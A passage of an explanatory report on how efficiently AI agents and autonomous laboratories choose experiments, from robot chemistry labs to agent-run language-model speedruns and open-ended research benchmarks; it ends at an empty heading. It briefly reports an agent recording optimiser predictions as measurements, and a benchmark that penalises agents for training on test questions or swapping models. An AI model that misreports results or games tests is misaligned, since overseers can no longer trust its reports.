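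Another hybrid, Centaur, runs CMA-ES and lets a language model override some of its proposals. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared it with other methods for tuning the training of a small language model. Classical methods consistently beat language-model agents when both could change only a fixed list of settings. Letting the agents edit the training code narrowed the gap but did not close it. Centaur did best, using its language model on only 30% of the trials. The evidence for hybrids is mixed, however, since *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites work in which a language model alone matched or beat a hybrid in some settings.

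The language model in Murphy's Model Discovery Agent only proposes formulas, and numerical methods do the rest. Murphy also tested a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, without these numerical methods. In one version, the model chose its own experiments and then predicted new outcomes directly from the data. In another, it made predictions from the experiments that the full program had chosen. The full program needed fewer experiments than either version to reach a given accuracy, both on enzyme reactions and on simulated diabetes patients, where it could choose only four experiments per patient. It also predicted the behaviour of simulated neurons better. Because the second version had the same data as the full program, some of the gap came from fitting explicit formulas instead of asking the language model for predictions. The full program also used much more numerical computation, which is worthwhile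 only when experiments cost more than computation.

The Model Discovery Agent had a less consistent advantage over LLM-AutoSciLab, another automated scientist, which combines a language model with a program that searches for formulas. LLM-AutoSciLab was less accurate on average, but on one of the three example reactions Murphy shows, its error after 15 experiments was 0.018, against 0.115 for the Model Discovery Agent.

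### Giving the agent an optimiser

A language model's weakness at search without tools may not matter if an agent can call a statistical optimiser. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* with Sara, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Sara can get predictions and suggestions from a Gaussian-process program, change the range of the search, or ignore the advice and try something else.

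On disguised test functions, where prior knowledge could not help, Sara did about as well as Ax, a standard Bayesian optimiser. Two other methods that used the same language model, including Centaur, did much worse, sometimes worse than random sampling. When the researchers described the problem in words, Sara did better than Ax because it could also use prior knowledge. The reply therefore succeeds for problems of this kind, because the tool makes up for the model's weakness and the model adds knowledge that the tool lacks.

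The agent still has to use the tool sensibly. In early tests, Sara sometimes accepted every suggestion, which reduced it to an ordinary optimiser, or wrote a loop that ran many trials without looking at the results in between. In rare cases, it recorded the optimiser's predictions as if they were measurements. Brunzema and colleagues reduced these failures with explicit instructions, but Sara still sometimes ran trials in a loop without checking the results.

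Rowstron and Chadha asked an agent called Albert to mix 40 compounds into the best possible alloy, with a penalty for every experiment after the first 15. Letting the agent write code helped surprisingly little overall. With code, Gemini 3.1 achieved the best average quality but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini often wrote optimisers so large that they exceeded the time or memory limit. When GPT-5.4 could also keep general advice from earlier runs, it needed only about 22 experiments.

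Someone also has to define the options to be searched. An optimiser can tune a learning rate, because the setting is a number and each trial returns a score, but it can't suggest a new kind of model design or detect that the best option lies outside its list. Past results are often the best guide to new ideas for what to search. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) tested how much the results help at this stage. A numerical program chose the experiments in every condition, while the language model proposed the hypotheses. Prediction error was highest when the model was shown neither how probable its earlier hypotheses had become nor where their predictions had failed, and lowest when it was shown both. An agent with a perfect optimiser would therefore still need to learn from its experiments to decide what to try next.

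## What autonomous laboratories have measured

Most of the tests in the previous section used stored data or simulations. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses real experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. One example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which tries to make new solid materials. Its robots mix powders, bake them in a furnace and scan the product with X-rays. An AI agent then interprets the scan and proposes the next round.

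### The acceleration factor

Such a laboratory can beat a human researcher by running more experiments a day or by needing fewer experiments. The acceleration factor measures only the second advantage. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define it as

*acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the new method needs*

where both methods have to reach the same target. Suppose the target is a recipe among the best 1% of all possible recipes. A random search has an even chance of finding one after 69 experiments, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 1/2. If the laboratory's software gets there in 12, its acceleration factor is 69 ÷ 12, or about 6. If the robots also run ten times as many experiments a day as a person, the laboratory reaches the target about 60 times sooner than a person who chooses at random.

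The factor depends on the target. A random search needs 693 experiments for an even chance of finding one of the best 0.1% of recipes. If the software needs 30, its factor rises to 23. One robot that searched for tough mechanical structures has a factor of 18 or 56, depending on which level of toughness counts as success.

Adesiji and colleagues collected 33 acceleration factors from published work. They range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The authors observe that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables, because random search copes badly with large spaces. Grouping their figures shows that most of the rise comes early:

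| Variables in the problem | Factors reported | Median factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 7.4 |

Most of these figures come from replaying stored data. The seven from new physical experiments have a higher median, 18, although three of them come from the same research group. A more serious problem is that only about 40% of the papers on autonomous laboratories compared their method with any other. Teams whose software saved little may have been less likely to publish a comparison.

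Most factors also use a weak reference, random or grid search, which few experienced scientists would use. Only two of the 33 factors involve human experts. Both are 1.3, and in one of them the method tested against the experts was random search. In a larger contest to optimise a chemical reaction with ten variables, 50 chemists did better than a Bayesian optimiser for the first five experiments. The optimiser overtook their average by the 15th and found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. People may therefore fall further behind software as problems grow, but the evidence for this is thin.

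### Robot scientists before language models

Ross King and colleagues built Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes and could start more than a thousand growth experiments a day. In 2009 they reported that Adam had tested 20 of its own hypotheses about which genes produce certain enzymes and found support for 12. In 2004 they had found that an earlier robot's method of selecting experiments cost a third as much as always running the cheapest available experiment, and a hundredth as much as selecting at random.

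In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to find better catalysts for making hydrogen from water with light. Times Higher Education's *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* (2020) attributes the speed partly to the robot's 21.5-hour working day. The robot averaged 86 experiments a day, so a person a thousand times slower would spend nearly 12 days on each one. The figure is therefore hard to believe as a comparison of working speed, and the long hours are no evidence of how well the robot chose its experiments. Automation still makes some discoveries practical by running long series of experiments. Nessa Carson, an industrial chemist, told Chemistry World that running 688 experiments by hand would probably have deterred even the most diligent chemist.

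Sisson reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (2026) that the A-Lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In 2023, its team announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists argued that the software had analysed the X-ray scans poorly, and that many of the materials were known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the software assumed. *Nature* later corrected the team's paper. If a laboratory misidentifies its products, running experiments faster only produces errors faster, and any count of successes per experiment is wrong.

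### GPT-5 and protein synthesis

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a tube, using the contents of broken-open cells, usually bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked the model to make a standard fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes, the robots ran each recipe four times, and the model used the measurements to design the next round.

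In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes, or about 160 a day. (R&D World gives the more widely reported figure of 36,000 experiments.) The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

This result is impressive, but it does not show how well GPT-5 chose its experiments. The record came from another laboratory's published work, and Smith and colleagues did not run a parallel campaign with random recipes, an ordinary optimiser or human designers, so we cannot calculate an acceleration factor.

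People also improved the process. During the first round, GPT-5 flagged that repeats of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. Staff changed the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Before the fourth round, they switched to a different DNA design, prepared the cell extract better, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the record. Costs and yields improved sharply in that round, but it is impossible to tell from this experiment how much each change contributed.

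The new recipe costs about $1,280 per litre, down from $1,676, and produces 27% more protein. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the old recipe's cost, so the staff's work on both may have mattered a lot. But GPT-5 also contributed useful knowledge, having suggested several of the ingredients critical to the record-holders' success before it saw their paper.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. Running many experiments can also make up for poor choices about which ones to run. In a chemistry project with GPT-5.4, the main discovery came from testing the chemical TEMPO. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski writes that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given that test low priority and missed the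 discovery.

### A language model against chemists

In July 2026, the Liverpool group behind the mobile robot published a direct comparison. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, had chemists and a language model use the same automated equipment, again to make hydrogen with light. All started from 23 batches of results that the model had designed. The chemists then ran 160 more experiments, and the model did the same in two separate campaigns. Finally, the team repeated the best recipe from each campaign 15 times:

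| Campaign | Distinct recipes tested | Hydrogen from best recipe (µmol per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 88 | 126 ± 8 |
| Model, first campaign | 75 | 117 ± 17 |
| Model, second campaign | 64 | 103 ± 15 |

The chemists found the most active recipe. Their lead over the model's first campaign is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, but their lead over the second campaign is more than five standard errors.

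*La Agente Óptima* reports that the chemists spent about 35 person-hours deciding what to test, while the model needed about one hour and completed experiments at twice the rate. In this contest, however, the model probably learned less from each experiment than the chemists did.

The model wasted some experiments through simple errors. In the shared phase, it submitted a batch identical to the previous one. Later it failed to use an earlier result, that 1.25 ml of platinum solution worked better than 0.5 ml under the shorter light exposure then in use. The team blamed the model's limited context window and failures of its data-analysis tool. They reran the last four batches with a new prompt, but the model made the same mistake.

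### An agent that supervises an optimiser

Óptima, the agent in *La Agente Óptima* (September 2026), leaves most choices to Bayesian optimisation. A language model sets up the search, monitors its progress and changes the plan when needed. In one test on an automated platform, Óptima raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30.0% in its best starting experiment to 58.8% after 23 experiments. A human-directed campaign on the same platform, also using Bayesian optimisation, had reached 70.9% after 50 experiments.

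Óptima's campaign was 13% cheaper overall, even though the language model, at $110, cost more than the chemistry. Only two of its experiments gave no yield, compared with 27 in the human-directed campaign. But Óptima never matched the human-directed campaign's yield, so these savings don't amount to an acceleration factor of 50 ÷ 23. The human-directed campaign was already at 63.9% when it had spent as much on materials as Óptima did in total. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, which was told to save reagents and light as well as raise the yield in the first 20 experiments. There was also only one campaign on each side, so luck could have had a large effect on the result.

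### How often people step in

Autonomous laboratories still need people to be available, at least remotely. At the A-Lab, experiments stop and a graduate student receives an alert when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. Sisson describes students logging in from bed to check the cameras and fix the problem.

Óptima's campaign lasted 128 hours, but the equipment was in use for only 34. Nights and a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware took up most of the rest. The operator gave the agent instructions or replies 69 times, or three for each valid experiment. In Liverpool's second campaign, the model's data analysis failed in four of the ten batches, and a person had to restart it each time. The Liverpool equipment measured liquids reliably, but 28% of its powder doses were off by at least 0.2 mg, enough to change the sample's recipe.

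Faults are worse when they enter the data unnoticed. In another campaign, Óptima searched for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. Its program recorded every failed test as 180°, as if the mixture had performed very badly. When one recipe required more ethanol than the equipment could supply, the program recorded 180°, and the optimiser avoided high ethanol levels in its next eight suggestions. Then a lamp shifted slightly, the camera could not measure two promising mixtures, and the program recorded 180° for those too.

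The agent recognised the mistake when it reviewed the results. With the operator's approval, it started a new search from the 18 valid measurements, so it did not have to repeat any experiments. It finished at 67.8° and correctly warned that these two ingredients probably could not reach the target. But the agent could not have known about the lamp fault, because no sensor reported it and the experimenter who found it had not told the agent.

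### A backlog of untested ideas

Robots can currently automate only some kinds of experiment. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites James Zou of Stanford University as saying that these are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Most scientists therefore use AI for reading, writing, analysis and ideas, while their experiments take about as long as before.

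A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech included a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them about seven hours a week. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output.

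These are the researchers' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A longer list of hypotheses also doesn't prove that there are good ideas waiting to be tested. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that it did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. About half of the researchers said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so part of the backlog may consist of modest ideas that would teach little even if tested.

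A laboratory with too many ideas gains more from choosing among them than from generating more. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) therefore treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

### From wet laboratories to AI research

AI research avoids many of these delays because its experiments are digital. An agent can write the code, start a training run and read the result without a robot or a supply of reagents, and it can resume a saved run after a fault. Each mixture in Ginkgo's laboratory had to react for about 20 hours, however many robots were free, whereas a developer can often finish a training run sooner by using more chips, or stop it early if it is clearly failing.

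Automation also has less to add when experiments are digital. Adam and its successors sped up research largely by automating manual lab work, which had limited the number of experiments. In AI research, computers already run the experiments, and the number of chips limits how many they can run. If a company's research chips are busy 60% of the time, agents that keep them busy around the clock can increase experimentation by at most two-thirds. Codreanu makes a similar point about computational sciences, which can test ideas without a laboratory but still run short of compute and good data.

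Autonomous laboratories and AI research share some measurement problems. A training run that crashes because of a faulty chip gives no evidence about the idea under test, and a program that records the crash as a low score will mislead an optimiser just as Óptima's 180° readings did. Quick tests can also mislead. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose that an agent estimate a metal's tensile strength from a quick hardness test and run the full measurement only when the estimate is uncertain. They have not yet reported results, but they warn that the hardness test fails when hidden pores weaken the metal. Similarly, a small training run can miss a problem that appears only in a large model.

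The typical acceleration factor of 6 is a poor guide to what agents could save in AI research. It is relative to choosing experiments at random, which AI researchers rarely do. The relevant comparison is with skilled people, and in the few available results software ranges from modestly better to worse. The factor is also based only on the number of experiments, not their size. An agent that needs a third as many training runs as a human team, but makes each run three times as large, has an acceleration factor of 3 and saves no compute.

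## Agents improving a fixed score on a fixed compute budget

Much of AI research consists of improving a number, such as the time a training run takes or the loss a model reaches. Researchers can compare agents with skilled people on these tasks by giving both the same machine for the same amount of time. Experiments in autonomous laboratories rarely include such a comparison. Agents often run hundreds of trials, so researchers can also see how they use their compute budget.

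### Experts and agents on the same tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published an early comparison called RE-Bench in 2024. It has seven environments, each with a starting solution and a score to improve. One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. Another is to use small training runs to predict good settings for a larger one. METR scaled the scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

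With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. They therefore probably led early because they tested more solutions, and fell behind later because the experts gained more from each test.

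Those models are now two years old. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update rates models by how long the models' tasks take people, and adds much longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

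Human working time is a good measure of a task's difficulty, but it doesn't measure how much compute an agent used to finish it. METR's pilot study of people working with AI, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), has the same limitation. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the study counted only active human time, so the speed-up could have come from Fable 5 choosing better experiments or simply running more of them in the background.

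### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a very simple program for automated experiments on a small language model. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a text file that tells the agent what to aim for and what it may change.
2. The agent edits the training code, a single file of about 630 lines that contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop.
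3. The program trains the model for about five minutes.
4. It measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old code. Then it returns to step 2.

Every trial gets the same five minutes of compute, so an edit that slows training down has to make up for it within that time. But the loop also rejects any change that would improve the score only in a longer run.

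In about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes to a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that these changes carried over to a 24-layer model. They cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The success rate was therefore about 20 in 700, or 1 in 35. Training became 12% faster, or about 0.6% for each successful change and less than 0.02% for each trial. If the search ran on the same machine as the full training runs, it would take about 220 such runs, each 0.22 hours shorter than before, to save the 48 hours the search used. Few people train a GPT-2 that often, so the search is worthwhile mainly if the changes also help much larger models.

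Garry's List reports a higher success rate for a run on eight H100 chips, in which the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, or about 1 in 10. This may be partly because the agent kept any change that improved the score, while the 20 changes also had to work on a larger model.

Some edits will improve the score by luck. If none of the 276 edits had any effect and scores varied only at random from run to run, the first edit would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. These chances, down to 1 in 277 for the last edit, add up to 5.2, so the loop would keep about five useless edits. The best score would be almost three standard deviations better than the original. Retesting the kept changes on fresh runs, as Karpathy did with the larger model, helps catch these false improvements.

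According to Fortune (2026), some critics said that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that AI companies have used for years to search for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those earlier methods were much weaker because they lacked an agent that can write arbitrary code, read papers and form hypotheses. Both sides are partly right. As an earlier section described, classical methods beat agents when researchers limited both to the same fixed list of settings, but agents have the advantage of being able to change things that aren't on the list.

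### Language-model speedruns

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. It is a small-scale version of real pretraining, but its results sometimes carry over to larger models. Contestants adopted Muon, an optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training), which Moonshot later used to train Kimi K2.

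*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents to reproduce each human record in this contest, starting from the previous one. Agents based on models such as R1 and o3-mini could not match the human speed-ups, even when given detailed explanations of the code changes.

A year later, agents were setting records. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes letting GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on the company's idle chips for two weeks. They competed on the optimiser track, where the goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimiser and a few related parts of the code. The agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

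Those agents could study what people had already submitted. In a later test, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and ran 18 models on the same track, for a total of 153 runs. Each agent had eight H200 chips for up to about nine days. It started from code that needed 3,290 steps, with no information about a better method except that one existed. The best result people had claimed by then was 2,600 steps.

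Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to that claim. Opus 5 closed 54% and Kimi K3 52%, while no other model closed more than 40%. The software around a model also mattered. Kimi K3 got its 52% with Prime Intellect's agent program, but closed only 46% in a longer run with Moonshot's.

The score counts steps rather than time, so an optimiser that makes each step slower can still set a record. Prime Intellect is not sure that the winning methods would work in real training runs. But the test is larger than some that AI companies use, such as OpenAI's version for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used one H100 for less than a day.

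### What the better experimenters did

Prime Intellect reports that nearly all the models had similar ideas and differed mainly in how they ran their experiments. The main difficulty was noise. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times and reach an average loss slightly below the target, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tries. Testing every idea that thoroughly would have used up the budget, so agents had to decide how many runs to give each one.

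The weaker models often gave up on a whole family of ideas after one run. Some also took their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique, row normalisation, because of bugs in its own code. The stronger models repeated borderline tests on three random seeds and did all eight runs only when they had good reason to expect a record.

The instructions slightly overstated how much results varied between seeds. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured this variation itself, and most of the best results came from these runs. In 42 runs, it also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss slightly, because the chips do not calculate in exactly the same way each time. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on the same seed can detect smaller differences with the same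 amount of compute.

Good experimenters also revisited old results. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of an earlier record recipe after a new technique made them useless. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had already tuned under an older recipe. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. A strict keep-or-discard loop would reject both changes in such a pair because it would test them separately.

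Sometimes the best decision was not to start a training run. DeepSeek V4 Pro tested several update rules in a small simulation on a CPU and learned that its first target was mathematically impossible. But Kimi K3 used a similar simulation to design a theoretically cleaner update, which did worse in actual training.

These observations come from reading the agents' logs. The stronger models may have done better for other reasons, such as knowing more about optimisers, so the test does not show how much each habit contributed. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) treats producing one as a separate ability from improving a defined score.

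### What a best score hides

Most benchmarks report the best result an agent reached and at most cap the resources it could use. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a typical example, gives an agent a base model (one that has only been pretrained) and ten hours on one H100 to raise the model's score on a particular test as much as possible. The agent has internet access but gets no starter code or training data. If an AI judge finds that the agent trained on the test questions or swapped in another model, the agent receives the base model's score. With four base models and seven tests, a full evaluation takes up to 280 GPU-hours.

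The cap makes the comparison fair, since every agent can use the same ten GPU-hours. But an agent that reaches a given score after two GPU-hours gets the same result as one that needs all ten, although it was five times as efficient.

Repeated trials can also hide bad choices. Imagine one agent whose ideas work 20% of the time and another whose ideas work 2% of the time, on a task where a single working idea is enough for full marks. Their chances of full marks depend on how many trials they get:

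| Trials | Agent with 20% success | Agent with 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 64% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

With 200 trials, the agents look almost equal, even though one needs five trials on average to find a working idea and the other needs 50. A benchmark with a large budget and trials that use little compute will therefore hide most of the difference in experiment efficiency.

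Restarting the whole agent has a similar effect. To reduce the influence of luck, Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, and after 24 hours continued the best one if it looked promising. Opus 5's best run lasted 2.9 days. If two other runs stopped after a day each, the result took 4.9 days of machine time, about two-thirds more than the best run alone.

### Reading efficiency from a curve

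A curve of the best score so far against the compute used contains much more information than the final score. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives enough data to sketch such curves for the speedrun. The table shows how many steps each model's best run had removed from the starting 3,290, after one day and at the end:

| Model | Steps removed after 1 day | Steps removed by the end | Length of run (days) | Experiments | Steps removed per experiment |
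|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 | 811 | 0.70 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 | 292 | 1.27 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 | 427 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 | 963 | 0.26 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 50 | 58 | 3.7 | 489 | 0.12 |

Fable 5 was ahead of Opus 5 after one day, but the last column makes Opus 5 look nearly twice as efficient because Fable 5 kept going while improvements became harder to find. Eight chips provide 192 GPU-hours a day, so Fable 5 removed about 1.5 steps per GPU-hour on the first day. Over the remaining 7.7 days, it removed 284 more steps with about 1,480 GPU-hours, so its efficiency fell almost eightfold, to 0.19 steps per GPU-hour. Averaging over a whole run therefore makes agents that run for longer look less efficient.

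One fair way to compare agents is to give them the same budget and compare their scores. After one day, GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 steps ahead of Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 finished 24 steps ahead, in about half the time. The ranking therefore depends on the budget, as it did for the people and agents in RE-Bench.

Another way to compare agents is to fix the score and compare the compute each needs to reach it, as the acceleration factor does. Opus 5 got down to 3,045 steps within a day, or 192 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was still at 3,160 by then and reached 3,042 sometime before its run ended at 6.1 days. It therefore needed more than 192 GPU-hours, and possibly as many as 1,170, for about the same result. The full curve of its score over time would narrow this range. The ratio between the two agents' compute can also change with the target score, so one number can't describe an agent's efficiency on every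 part of the task.

Fable 5's efficiency may have fallen because the easy improvements ran out, rather than because it became a worse experimenter. Researchers could test this by giving another agent Fable 5's code from the end of the first day and measuring how much compute that agent needs to match Fable 5's later progress.

These curves also don't show whether agents use compute more efficiently than people do. The speedrun's public history gives a rough idea of how much human effort went into each record, but it doesn't fully account for the compute contestants used on failed ideas. A direct comparison would require people to log every run, including failures, as Prime Intellect did for the agents.

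## Agents attempting open-ended machine learning research

Every task in the previous section gave the agent a number to improve, and usually working code to start from. Researchers often start with only a question, and must find an idea, decide what evidence would support it and recognise when to drop it. Few tests cover this work, because each needs a problem that people have solved but that is absent from the model's training data.

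### Papers with the method removed

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests agents on five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025, with each paper's main idea removed. The agent gets the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the paper tried to beat, and has to invent a better one. It has one GPU for up to 24 hours and $10 to $20 of model use.

An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 attempts, by 11.5%. In that attempt it also beat the original paper's method for explaining a model's predictions on time-series data. On average, though, it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks, so it often failed before the quality of its idea could matter. Its performance levelled off after about nine hours. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

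Earlier agents struggled even with more help. In EXP-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that supplied the research question and some of the code, they completed only 0.5% of experiments correctly from start to finish.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a similar test with at least 125 times as much compute, 3,000 GPU-hours per agent. Owen and Bye published the first results in October 2026. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, that would beat a strong existing baseline. They also compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

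On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only gains within the rules, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success. Many human projects fail and never become papers, so a human team with the same assignment and 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. The test shows that the agents fell far short of a good result, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical research team.

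### When the agent already has the idea

Owen and Bye also ran the task with models that knew about SDPO. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training, and in a separate run they gave Fable 5 its text:

| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain at similar training time |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Best score of any agent, but below SDPO's |
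| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO and abandoned it |
| Fable 5 | Full text supplied | Below SDPO's score |

If the agents had lacked only the idea, the last three runs should have matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas is still a bottleneck too. The runs with memorised knowledge are weaker evidence, since a model may remember a method without every detail that makes it work. Astra, for example, rebuilt only part of SDPO. The run with the full text avoids that problem, but it is a single run, and papers often leave out practical details too.

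Fable 5.1 had a good idea but gave it up after several negative experiments. A faulty implementation can make a good idea look bad, as it did for Grok 4.5 in the nanoGPT speedrun. Executing ideas therefore requires judgement about experiments as well as programming. Wrongly rejecting an idea is especially wasteful, because the agent loses the idea as well as the compute it used on the test.

On problems with clear scores, agents may not need human ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. However, public benchmarks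 already measured each behaviour, and one training run took about half an hour, so the agents could quickly find out whether an idea worked.

### Questions from unpublished papers

SDPO stopped being a clean test of invention once newer models' training data included descriptions of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. The researchers who wrote each paper gave the agent their central question without hinting at promising approaches, then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

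One research question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble the data it was built on. Each agent used Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate GPU credits and full web access.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6. Twelve collaborators surveyed before the experiment had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance.

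The agents did the engineering well. They repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about errors, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on them. The reviewers also liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early approaches.

The trouble began when the agents tested those hypotheses on small datasets, which they had picked by hand or generated artificially, and dropped ideas after weak results. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agents tried their most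 ambitious ideas first, so rejecting ideas hastily left them with the least interesting ones.

Neither agent started again with a new approach after reviewers criticized its drafts. The agents could have their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

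### When quick rejection makes sense

Dropping ideas after a small test is sometimes efficient. Suppose a small test detects a real improvement 30% of the time and a larger one detects it 80% of the time. The larger test needs 3.8 times as many runs, according to the noise formula in an earlier section, so the small test finds about 40% more good ideas per run. A lab with an endless supply of equally promising ideas should use small tests and recheck the apparent successes.

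By contrast, an agent with six ideas and 110 spare hours would do better to retest the most promising ideas that failed, using more data. Small tests would reject 70% of its good ideas, and it has no others to replace them. The right size for an experiment therefore depends partly on how many other ideas are waiting for the same chips. The agents in the shadow evaluations acted as if many were waiting.

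### Misleading reports and the cost of checking

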